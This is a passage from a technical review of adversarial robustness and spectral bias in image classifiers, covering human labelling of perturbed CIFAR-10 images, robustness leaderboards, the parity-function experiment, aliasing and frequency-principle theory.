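The votes also give a version of the label function without jumps, the share of people who say "cat" for each image. This share can fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the image changes, and Bernstein's inequality could in principle apply to it.

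### Random noise

Ho-Phuoc also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the test images. This noise exceeds the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. It changes over half of the pixel values by more than that amount and moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, compared with a maximum of 1.74 within the radius. One new participant labelled 1,000 noisy images and got 90.10 per cent right. Two networks that scored 96 and 97 per cent on the clean images fell to 52 and 61 per cent on the noisy ones.

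One participant is weak evidence, and nobody measured that person's accuracy on clean images. But even if noise explains the entire difference from the students' average, it lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

Larger studies of other photographs found similar results. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) reports about 83,000 human trials with twelve kinds of image degradation. People handled nearly all of them better than three well-known networks did. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people and networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but people were far more accurate on images with added noise or blur.

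Training on distorted images closes most of this gap. Geirhos found that networks trained this way outperform people on the exact distortion they trained on, but fail on other distortions. The degraded images must therefore contain enough information to recover the label, and ordinary networks' errors come from how they process it. Claim 3 seems to hold for random perturbations near the usual size.

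### The images that fooled the most robust network

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative study of CIFAR-10 perturbations chosen by an attacker rather than at random. The team wanted to find out why networks remain so vulnerable on such a simple dataset. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict the error from the network's size and the amount and quality of the data. The predicted accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent as all three increase without limit.

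Their best network was trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images as well as the real ones. It correctly classified 93.68 per cent of the clean test images, and 73.71 per cent after AutoAttack, a standard set of four automatic attacks, had perturbed them by up to 8/255. It misclassified the remaining 2,629 perturbed images.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 perturbed images, and so did GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Each had to choose one of the ten classes and state low or high confidence. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

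Of the invalid images, 39 per cent are "deceptive", meaning that most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. In the published examples, a perturbed cat has gained features of a bird and a perturbed horse looks like a dog, while the clean versions are much clearer. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

| Outcome under attack | Test images |
|---|---|
| The network is right | 7,371 |
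| The network is wrong, and the image is valid | 1,902 |
| The network is wrong, and the image is ambiguous | about 443 |
| The network is wrong, and the image is deceptive | about 284 |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set at 90.46 per cent. This assumes that people would label all 7,371 of the other images correctly, which implies that the average person got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right, or 64 per cent. GPT-4 got 44 per cent. The assumption is generous, since Ho-Phuoc's students mislabelled about 6 per cent of even the clean images. If people mislabelled 5 per cent of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to 86.8 per cent.

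The human figure of 90.46 per cent and the predicted ceiling near 90 per cent could each easily be several points off, so their close match is less impressive than it looks. The ceiling comes from extending a fitted curve to infinite data and using a straight line to convert loss to accuracy, far beyond the best accuracy any of the networks reached. The human figure depends on an assumption about the 7,371 images that nobody relabelled, about three quarters of the test set.

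The design has other weaknesses. The labellers belonged to the team, and the web page they used told them that the images were perturbed. This could have raised or lowered the count of invalid images. For example, someone who knows an image was altered may look for the original object in it. The labellers also had no option to answer "none of these". The images that fooled the network were harder than average even before perturbation. People were 25 per cent less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, so their clean accuracy was between 85 and 89 per cent, depending on whether the 25 is relative or in percentage points. Some of the 727 were therefore probably ambiguous before the attack.

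AutoAttack searched for the perturbations most harmful to one network, and the study included no random ones for comparison. So 727 in 10,000 is not the rate at which small random perturbations change labels.

The figure is not an upper bound for the worst case either. Nobody relabelled the 7,371 perturbed images that the network got right, and some of those may no longer look like their original class. For the other 2,629, people saw only one of the possible perturbations of each image within the radius. The attack was aimed at the network, so an attack aimed at people would presumably change their labels more often. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their numbers don't represent how people would perform if attacked directly.

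The study does establish that label-changing perturbations exist within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and aren't extremely rare. This is compatible with the 54/255 separation between the classes, which concerns only the unperturbed images.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives anecdotal evidence from CIFAR-100 that small changes can alter how people label an image. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that an attack had changed by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience consistently chose road for the perturbed house and mountain for the perturbed sea, as the network had. Two images are weak evidence, and Fort, who helped design the defence under attack, had a reason to argue that the attack's successes were unfair. The note is mainly about an error that could undermine this kind of evidence.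 A rival team's attack had started each round from the already perturbed image, so its changes built up to as much as 160/255 without the team noticing.

### Perturbations that steer what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used larger photographs and more participants. The photographs came from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. They used four versions of a 50-layer ResNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained, and searched with each for perturbations that would move an image either away from its own class or towards a chosen one. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine classes.

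Perturbations found using an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. With an adversarially trained network and a Euclidean limit of 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The method also worked when it started from photographs collected on the internet, with 55 per cent of answers matching the target.

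Changing each of an image's 150,528 values by 8/255 would move it by 12.2. The limit of 30 is about two and a half times as far, so the experiment doesn't show that people's labels are unstable at 8/255 on ImageNet. For comparison, two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that people's perception is stable under *random* perturbations up to 30, so the effect of a perturbation depends on how its direction is chosen as well as on its size.

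This is possible because images have so many dimensions. A random perturbation is spread over all of them, so its component in any one direction is typically its length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. That square root is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a random perturbation of length 1.74 moves the image only about 0.03 in the one direction that would turn a horse into a dog. An attacker who knows that direction can move the image 55 times as far along it with a perturbation of the same length. For the ImageNet pictures the ratio is 388.

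Random noise therefore measures how fast the label varies in an average direction, while a successful attack measures it in one of the steepest directions. Claim 3 holds up well under random noise and less well under attacks. This has limited bearing on response frequency, because any label function with two classes has a boundary and some images will lie close to it. A few per cent of label changes don't make the whole function fast-varying, but they do show that it isn't flat within the radius around every image.

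### Classifiers that are too stable

Stability is a virtue in a classifier only where the label is stable. Tramèr and colleagues make this precise by defining, for an image $x$ with label $y$, the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the answer people would give, and $\bot$ means that they see no class. Strictly, claim 3 is that $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is larger than 8/255 for nearly every CIFAR-10 image. By this definition, turning a cat into an unrecognisable smudge doesn't count as a change of label. Of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, only the 284 or so deceptive ones (2.8 per cent of the test set) clearly count as changes of label.

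Suppose a classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation up to some radius. If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier must be wrong on at least one perturbed version of $x$, because its answer stays the same when the label changes. If the radius is smaller, an attacker may still find perturbations slightly larger than the radius that fool the classifier without changing the label. The value of $\varepsilon^*$ differs between images, so no single radius is right for all of them.

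The altered MNIST digits described earlier are an example of the first problem. For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then used that digit to alter the original within the radius. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label. Their labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

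Raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the share of altered digits with a new label from 21 to 37 per cent. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, and at radius 0.4 people agreed on a new label for 88 per cent of them. The computer search evidently missed many label-changing perturbations, which is another reason not to treat the 727 CIFAR-10 images as an upper bound.

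They then tested a classifier proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87 per cent of MNIST digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by computer, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time, as the proof would suggest, but matched people's answers only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched people's answers 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof is correct, but a change of up to 0.4 can be large enough to change the correct label.

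Less robust networks did better on this test. Among the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's new labels on 33 per cent, and two networks designed to resist such changes matched none. Agreement fell as the radius used in adversarial training increased, even at radii below 0.1.

The MNIST radii are about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But Tramèr and colleagues cite 2018 work by Sharif and others in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' theorem still allows a classifier whose answers never change within a slightly larger radius, 27/255, of the dataset's images. Such a classifier would be wrong about the pictures that fooled those people. Labels on CIFAR-10 evidently become unreliable at a much smaller radius than the separation between classes would suggest, and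 this sometimes happens even at 8/255.

### Stable labels and unstable networks

Adversarial examples in the usual sense are the converse problem. People still see a cat in the perturbed picture, but the network classifies it as something else.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinarily trained network on its CIFAR-10 list correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of the clean test images, but 0.0 per cent when the images are attacked within a radius of 8/255. Perturbations found with ordinary networks barely affected the people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, so people would presumably still give nearly all of the misclassified images their original labels.

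Suppose the network's output is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an attack moves it from 0.9 to −0.9. The perturbation has a length of at most 1.74, so the output must have a slope of at least 1.03 somewhere along it. By Bernstein's inequality, the learned function then contains response frequencies above 0.16 cycles per unit of distance. The label function may contain such frequencies too, since it changes abruptly at class boundaries. But people's answers are stable around most test images, while the ordinary network's answer isn't stable around any of them.

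Training against attacks has narrowed the gap slowly. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04 per cent. The best score then rose to 65.87 per cent with a 2020 method and 70.69 per cent with a 2023 one. In April 2026, the top entry was still Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 2024, at 73.71 per cent. A variant of their network scored 75.28 per cent under the standard attack, but only 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to it. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent under an adapted attack.

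Two papers from late 2026 report higher figures at the same radius for networks that behave randomly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63 per cent for a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states, trained without adversarial examples. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 76.11 per cent for an adversarially trained network with noise added to its input and small trainable modules inserted. The DIGN network's accuracy on clean images is 82.31 per cent, well below that of the leaderboard's top entries.

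These scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. A random network gives a different gradient each time, so an attacker has to average over many runs to find a direction that works. Both papers report results from a version of AutoAttack designed for this, and Habibi and colleagues say their result was measured under a different protocol from the RobustBench figures. Measured accuracy can also fall as the attacker averages over more samples, as Ye and colleagues found when they left out an additional filtering step. When they removed the noise at test time, their network's accuracy under attack dropped to 37.38 per cent. On present evidence, the best accuracy under attack is around 74 to 77 per cent, though the evidence for the upper part of that range is weaker.

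Part of the remaining shortfall comes from invalid images. Removing all 727 of them from the test set raises the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and their estimate for people to 96.46 per cent. The network also misclassified 1,902 valid images, and these errors reflect a real gap between the function it learned and the label function. For the ordinary network, this gap covers almost the whole test set.

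Ordinary networks therefore generalise to new photographs without having learned how stable the labels are. The 50,000 training images are enough for about 95 per cent accuracy on clean images, but even with hundreds of millions of synthetic images and training against attacks, the best deterministic network is stable and correct on only about three quarters of the test set. A function can have most of its power at low response frequencies and still change its output in small regions near every image, so this doesn't refute claim 4. But whatever bias networks have towards slow functions is too weak to reproduce the stability of people's labels, so that stability can't explain the networks' accuracy on new photographs.

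## CIFAR-10 against the parity function

Claim 4 is that networks trained by gradient descent prefer functions with low response frequencies, and that this is why they generalise on images. To support the second half, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared CIFAR-10 with the parity function, a simple rule about strings of plus and minus ones. Networks classify new CIFAR-10 images well but fail on the parity function. Xu and colleagues argue that the same bias explains both results, because the CIFAR-10 labels are mostly low-frequency and the parity function is high-frequency.

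### A rule that flips with every entry

The parity function multiplies together the entries of a string $x$, each of which is +1 or −1:

$$f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}x_j$$

The parity function multiplies the entries of a string of +1s and −1s, so its value is +1 if the string contains an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise. Flipping any single entry reverses the value. A string with ten entries therefore has ten nearest neighbours, one for each possible flip, and all ten have the opposite value.

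Yet the parity function is very stable under small changes. Two different strings differ by the full range in at least one entry, so if the entries ran from 0 to 1, as pixel values do, the class separation would be 1, compared with 0.212 for CIFAR-10. A classifier that rounds each entry to the nearer allowed value and then multiplies is right on every string, and it keeps its answer under any change smaller than half the range. Parity is still not a low-frequency function, although the popular argument implies that this stability should make it one. Whether a function is too fast to learn depends on how quickly it varies compared with the spacing of the examples, which the size of a tolerable perturbation doesn't determine.

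The Fourier transform of the parity function, averaged over all $2^d$ strings, is

$$\hat f(\mathbf{k})=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{x}\Bigl(\prod_{j}x_j\Bigr)e^{-2\pi i\,\mathbf{k}\cdot x}$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the whole expression splits into one factor for each entry. Each factor averages over the two possible values of that entry:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(e^{-2\pi i k_j}-e^{2\pi i k_j}\bigr)=-i\sin(2\pi k_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat f(\mathbf{k})=(-i)^d\prod_{j}\sin(2\pi k_j)$$

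Each factor is 0 at $k_j=0$ and has its largest size, 1, at $k_j=\pm\tfrac14$. Higher frequencies add nothing new, because raising $k_j$ by ½ only multiplies the wave by −1 at every string. The power is therefore concentrated where every $k_j$ is ±¼, the highest frequency these inputs can represent. If all ten components shrink from ¼ to ⅛, the amplitude drops to 1/32. If any component is zero, the transform is zero, because knowing nine of the ten entries gives no information about the parity.

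### Two hundred strings out of 1,024

Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 strings picked at random from the 1,024 possible strings of ten entries. The network had two hidden layers of 500 and 100 units and small initial weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After training, it fitted the 200 strings but got the others wrong, so the transform of its output differed from the true transform at almost every frequency.

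A preference for slow functions is harmful on the parity function. A string outside the training set has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of its ten nearest neighbours inside it, and every such neighbour has the opposite answer. A rule that copied the nearest training string would therefore be right about 11 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. A network doesn't copy its neighbours, but a bias towards slow functions pushes it towards the same wrong answers.

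The 200 strings contain enough information to identify the parity function, and the network fails because it is biased toward the wrong kind of function. Suppose a learner considers only products of subsets of the entries, which gives 1,024 candidate functions. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each training string eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and 20 strings would nearly always leave only the right one.

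The CIFAR-10 evidence comes from the projection experiment described earlier. A small network scored 98 per cent on the training images and 72 per cent on the test images, and its output matched the dominant low frequencies of the labels. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the parity function, because shuffled labels would produce a similar low-frequency peak.

The two spectra also look more different than they should, because Xu and colleagues coded the parity answers as ±1, which average to zero, and the CIFAR-10 labels as 0 and 1. If the parity answers are coded as 0 and 1 too, the transform becomes

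$$\tfrac12\prod_j\cos(2\pi k_j)+\tfrac12(-i)^d\prod_j\sin(2\pi k_j)$$

This has two peaks of height 0.5, at zero and at ¼, along the line where all the $k_j$ are equal. Along the line where only one entry's frequency varies, the sine term vanishes and only the peak at zero remains. Someone who looked only along that second line would wrongly conclude that parity is low-frequency, and the CIFAR-10 projections could mislead in the same way.

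### Aliasing

Too few samples can make a fast wave look like a slow one, which is called aliasing. Suppose the target is a wave with nine cycles between 0 and 1, and the training set contains its values at the ten points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. At the point $m/10$ the wave has completed $9m/10$ cycles, which is $m$ whole cycles minus $m/10$ of a cycle. Whole cycles make no difference, so

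$$\sin\!\left(2\pi\cdot 9\cdot\tfrac{m}{10}\right)=-\sin\!\left(2\pi\cdot\tfrac{m}{10}\right)$$

An upside-down wave with a single cycle fits the ten samples exactly. Between the samples, the two waves are far apart. At 0.25, the target is at +1 and the single-cycle wave at −1. Evenly spaced samples can only identify waves with fewer cycles than half the number of samples, which is called the Nyquist limit. With ten samples, that means fewer than five cycles. A nine-cycle wave would need at least 19 samples.

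A network biased toward low frequencies will learn the single-cycle wave. Its training error is zero, but its mean squared error on new points is 1, twice what it would get by always outputting zero. Xu and colleagues predicted in 2018 that a network cannot generalise if its target has a large peak at a frequency too high for the samples to identify.

The same thing happens to parity. The answers average exactly zero over all 1,024 strings, but over 200 random strings their average is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. Similar accidental amplitudes appear at every frequency. Along the line of equal $k_j$, they are larger than the true amplitude up to a frequency of about 0.14. Xu and colleagues conclude that the network fits these accidental low-frequency components first and uses them to match the training answers, at the expense of the true high-frequency component.

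A wave can be hard to learn even with enough samples to identify it. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, trained a wide network on 20 evenly spaced samples of sine waves below the Nyquist limit. The error on 500 test points rose with the wave's frequency.

Xu and colleagues treat aliasing as negligible for CIFAR-10 because they find little power at high frequencies. Their projections can't establish that, and Spigler and colleagues found a long tail of fast-varying label power, which suggests that some aliasing occurs.

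### Why networks fit slow waves first

In a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of tanh units, each hidden unit computes $\tanh(wx+b)$, an S-shaped curve, and the output is a weighted sum of these curves. The weight $w$ sets the curve's steepness. If the weights $w$ are small, the curves rise gently, and it is hard to build a high-frequency wave from them.

Xu made this precise by splitting the squared error into contributions $L(k)$ from each frequency and calculating how strongly each one changes a parameter $\theta$ belonging to that unit:

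$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial\theta}\right|=A(k)\,e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}\,G$$

Here $k$ is in radians per unit of distance, $A(k)$ is the amplitude of the error remaining at that frequency, and $G$ collects factors that matter much less when $w$ is small. The exponential comes from the Fourier transform of tanh, which shrinks exponentially because tanh is smooth. If the errors at $k=1$ and $k=2$ are equally large, the exponential favours the lower frequency by a factor of 4.8 when $w=1$, over six million when $w=0.1$, and only 1.17 when $w=10$.

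Once the network has fitted the slow wave, $A(k)$ is close to zero at that frequency and the faster wave has the larger gradient. The 2019 paper proves that, until then, the slower wave has the larger gradient for every parameter, except for a share of possible weights that shrinks exponentially as the weights get smaller. The proof covers only this small type of network. Xu argues less formally that the reasoning extends to deeper networks and other activation functions, since most activation functions also have less power at higher frequencies.

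Very wide networks permit a more exact account, because their weights hardly move during training and the network behaves almost like a linear system. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, build on earlier work that divides the error on the training set into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of a kernel. Each pattern's share of the error shrinks at its own rate:

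$$e_i(t)=e_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of training steps, and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of pattern $i$. The error in that pattern falls to 5 per cent of its starting value after about $3/(\eta\lambda_i)$ steps. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine waves whose eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency, so a wave with four times the frequency takes 16 times as long to learn.

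Basri and colleagues tested the prediction for inputs on a circle, using a shallow network, a network with five hidden layers and a residual network with ten. Learning time grew as $k^{1.94}$, $k^{1.94}$ and $k^{2.11}$ respectively. For inputs on an ordinary sphere it grew roughly as $k^3$, and their calculations give steadily larger exponents in higher dimensions. When they thresholded the waves into two classes, the exponent on the circle was about 2.3, so the effect isn't limited to smooth targets.

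These rates can't carry over directly to photographs, because photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. If the exponent for CIFAR-10 were anywhere near its estimated 35 dimensions, a wave with double the frequency would take billions of times longer to learn. But the network that Wang and colleagues trained needed only three times as many passes through the data to learn shuffled labels as to learn the true ones.

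### When the preference fails

Large initial weights weaken the bias. Xu trained networks to reproduce a photograph from half of its pixel columns. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the network filled in the missing columns well. At 0.5, it fitted the training columns but produced noise in the missing ones, and the frequencies no longer converged in a clear order.

Luo and colleagues explain why in a simplified model of a very wide network with one hidden layer. They prove that training ends at the function $h$ that fits every example while minimising

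$$\sum_{\mathbf{k}}\gamma(\mathbf{k})^{-2}\,\bigl|\hat h(\mathbf{k})-\hat h_{\text{ini}}(\mathbf{k})\bigr|^2$$

where $h_{\text{ini}}$ is the network's output before training. The penalty $\gamma^{-2}$ grows with frequency, so the network fits the data with slow waves where it can. But the penalty applies only to *changes* from the initial output. Large initial weights produce an initial output full of fast waves, and the network keeps them wherever the training examples don't contradict them. If the experimenter subtracts the initial output so that the network starts from zero, the model predicts a low-frequency bias even with large weights.

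Another exception is a network without bias terms, the constants $b$ that shift each hidden unit. Basri and colleagues show that such a network with one hidden layer cannot represent waves with three, five or any higher odd number of cycles around a circle, though it can learn a four-cycle wave. When they trained one on 51 points from a three-cycle wave, it used only even frequencies to fit the points and was badly wrong between them. Practical networks nearly always have bias terms, but the example shows that the order of learning depends on the architecture as well as on frequency.

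Even when the bias is present, it only delays the learning of fast components. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a rounded sine wave. The test error fell while the network learned the main wave, then rose as it fitted the noise. Basri and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST after randomly changing half of the training labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test digits rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training early preserves the benefit only if the true pattern is the slow part.

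### A bound based on the target's frequency

Luo and colleagues turn the argument into a guarantee. They measure a target function $f$ by the same penalty, which gives a number they call the FP-norm:

$$\lVert f\rVert_\gamma=\Bigl(\sum_{\mathbf{k}}\gamma(\mathbf{k})^{-2}\,\lvert\hat f(\mathbf{k})\rvert^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

A target with much power at high frequencies has a large norm. If the network starts from zero and fits $n$ random examples exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average squared error on new data is at most

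$$\lVert f\rVert_\gamma\,\lVert\gamma\rVert\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $\lVert\gamma\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the $\gamma(\mathbf{k})^2$. Basri and colleagues give a simpler version for a pure sine wave on a circle, where the bound grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt n$. Doubling the frequency then requires four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

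Luo and colleagues say that the bound explains why networks fail on parity and on randomly labelled data. But an upper bound on the error, even a large one, can't show that the error is large, so the explanation still depends on the experiments.

The bound is also hard to apply to image labels, because labels jump from one class to another. A square wave has similar jumps, and its power falls as $1/k^2$. For networks built from ReLU units, the most common type, the penalty in one dimension grows as $k^2$. Every frequency in the square wave then adds about the same amount to the sum, so the sum is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

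Because the classes are separated, some smooth function matches the label of every image and changes gradually in between. Its norm is finite but could be enormous. In Luo and colleagues' model, the penalty grows at least as fast as frequency to the power $d+1$, where $d+1$ is 3,073 for CIFAR-10. They tested their theory on functions of one and two variables, so their conclusion that it explains good generalisation on real datasets is an extrapolation.

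### What the contrast can explain

Researchers have stated the explanation more boldly since 2019. *Spectral methods*, a 2026 article on machine learning with quantum computers, reports that spectral bias has been "hypothesised to be the core principle behind the success of deep learning". It also says that learning from examples requires assumptions about the true function, and that many models assume it is smooth.

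In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy is then no better than chance. Only the labels differ from ordinary training, so a network's bias can't produce generalisation unless it suits the labels.

This doesn't show that low frequency is what makes the true labels suitable. Any preference that fits the true labels better than random ones would give the same result. For example, a convolutional network also prefers functions that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, and that preference probably suits photographs too.

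Comparing the parity and CIFAR-10 experiments does not isolate the role of frequency, because they also differ in almost everything else. The parity experiment trains a fully connected network on 200 examples, while the CIFAR-10 experiment trains a convolutional network on 50,000. The parity inputs are spread evenly over all possible strings, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space.

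Parity is also the most extreme function to compare with. If one of ten entries is flipped at random, the product of $m$ chosen entries changes with probability $m/10$, which ranges from $1/10$ for copying a single entry ($m=1$) to $1$ for full parity ($m=10$). Comparing CIFAR-10 with full parity shows that its labels are not like parity, but not where they fall between these extremes. A better test would vary the frequency of the labels while keeping the images fixed, as later experiments do.

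A shared preference for low frequencies also can't explain why some networks generalise much better than others. The network in the 2019 paper misclassified 28 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the 200-layer ResNet of Jo and Bengio misclassified about 5 per cent. Depth may be one reason. When Xu and Zhou compared ResNets, the deeper ones gave their last layers a lower-frequency problem to solve and also had better validation accuracy. If these two results are connected, the important differences are in the features each network learns, which the shared preference doesn't determine.

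Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, directly varied the strength of the bias in three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. The versions were a 50-layer ResNet, a 101-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. The researchers strengthened the bias by making the ResNets' activation functions smoother and by scaling down some of the transformer's internal weights.

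To measure the bias, Chang and colleagues took pairs of photographs from different classes and gradually changed either the low or the high image frequencies of one towards those of the other. They recorded how much the network's class score changed per unit of distance, and divided the low-frequency result by the high-frequency one. A larger ratio means a stronger preference for coarse detail. The ratio compares sensitivity to *image* frequencies, although they interpret it as a bias towards simple functions. The table shows the results after further training on CIFAR-10.

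| Network | Strength of bias (ratio) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 1.59 | 96.01% |
| ResNet-50, smoother | 2.39 | 96.69% |
| ResNet-101, original | 0.57 | 96.87% |
| ResNet-101, smoother | 0.85 | 97.02% |
| Vision transformer, original | 3.18 | 98.12% |
| Vision transformer, scaled down | 3.31 | 98.04% |

Strengthening the bias raised the ResNets' accuracy by less than one percentage point and slightly lowered the transformer's. The strength of the bias doesn't predict accuracy across different networks, since the ResNet-101 has the weakest bias but is more accurate than both versions of the ResNet-50. Strengthening the bias helped somewhat more on two newer test sets collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Averaged over all three test sets, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 90.74 to 92.05 per cent.

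The best strength of bias depended on the task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, the ResNets did best with a bias only slightly stronger than the original, and the transformer did best with a weaker one. Chang and colleagues suggest that classifying these photographs requires more fine detail than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

When attacks followed the network's gradient and changed each pixel value by up to 0.03, a stronger bias usually made the networks less robust. Smoothing the ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 41 to 27 per cent under one common attack. These results seem to contradict the idea that low-frequency functions are stable, but the attacks were probably too weak to test it properly. Ordinarily trained networks score close to zero under strong attacks of this size, so an accuracy of 41 per cent suggests that the attack often missed perturbations that would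 have worked. A smoother network gives the attacker a more useful gradient, which could lower its accuracy without making it any less stable.

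## Waves added to labels, and paths between images

Fridovich-Keil, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and Rebecca Roelofs added waves of chosen response frequencies to the CIFAR-10 labels to find out which waves a network would learn. Unlike the comparison with parity, this experiment changed only the labels. They also tracked the predictions of ordinarily trained networks along straight lines from one photograph to another.

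### Waves in the labels

The wave experiment extends one by Rahaman and colleagues, who took MNIST images of two digits, labelled 0 and 1, and added $\beta\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$ to each label, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the image's Euclidean distance from an all-black image. When $k$ was small, the network learned the wave along with the digits, and its error on the true labels of new images rose. When $k$ was large, the network learned the digits first, so the lowest error it reached on those true labels during training barely rose, even when $\beta$ was large.

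That design needs a label that is a single number, so it handles only two classes. For ten classes, Fridovich-Keil's team used label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and shares it equally among all ten. The amount taken from an image $x$ follows a wave:

$$S(x)=\alpha\Bigl(1+\sin\bigl(2\pi f(\lVert x\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert)\bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \bar y=(1-S(x))\,y+\frac{S(x)}{10}$$

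Here $y$ is the original label written as ten numbers, and $\bar y$ is the softened label. The frequency is $f$, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert$ is the average norm of $x$, and $\alpha$ is at most 0.5. The label is unchanged where $S=0$, and every class gets 0.1 where $S=1$.

The team normalised the pixel values by subtracting the training images' mean and dividing by their standard deviation. An image's norm is then its distance from a picture of average colour, so it mostly reflects brightness and contrast. The standard deviation is about a quarter of the range from black to white, so one normalised unit is about 0.25 of the Euclidean distance units used so far. The highest frequency they tried, 0.1 cycles per normalised unit, is therefore about 0.4 cycles per ordinary unit.

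To see whether a network had learned the wave, they calculated its loss on 10,000 held-out images against the original labels and subtracted its loss against the softened ones. If a network gives the correct class probability $p$ and each wrong class $q$, the difference for one image works out as

$$-0.9\,S(x)\,\ln(p/q)$$

A network that is confident about every image scores far below zero, while one that has learned the wave is confident only where $S$ is small and scores closer to zero. The team recorded each network's lowest score during training, so a higher minimum means the network learned the wave more readily.

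The score's weakness is that a network with low confidence on every image also scores close to zero. With $\alpha=0.5$, a network that fits the wave perfectly scores about −0.60, and so does one that does not fit the wave and gives the correct class a probability of 30 per cent on every image. Using the minimum over training partly guards against this, since a network that learns the photographs before the wave has to pass through a confident stage.

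They trained six convolutional networks for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) on waves with frequencies from 0 to 0.1. The networks learned the lowest-frequency waves almost at once and never learned the highest-frequency ones. A narrow Wide-ResNet began to fit a wave of frequency 0.04 only after about 150 epochs, and was one of three networks that they judged had failed to fit that wave properly. Stronger weight decay made all six networks learn high-frequency waves later.

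| Network | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, width 32 | 89.4% |
| Wide-ResNet, width 160 | 90.2% |
| Shake-Shake, width 32 | 92.2% |
| Shake-Shake, width 96 | 93.5% |
| Shake-Shake, width 112 | 93.6% |
| PyramidNet | 95.8% |

These accuracies are for training on the original labels without data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

The experiment is good evidence for the first half of claim 4, that modern image networks learn slow functions first. It gives less support to the second half, that this preference makes them generalise. Within both the Wide-ResNet and the Shake-Shake family, the wider networks were more accurate, but they also learned a wave of frequency 0.039 more readily, so their preference for slow functions was weaker.

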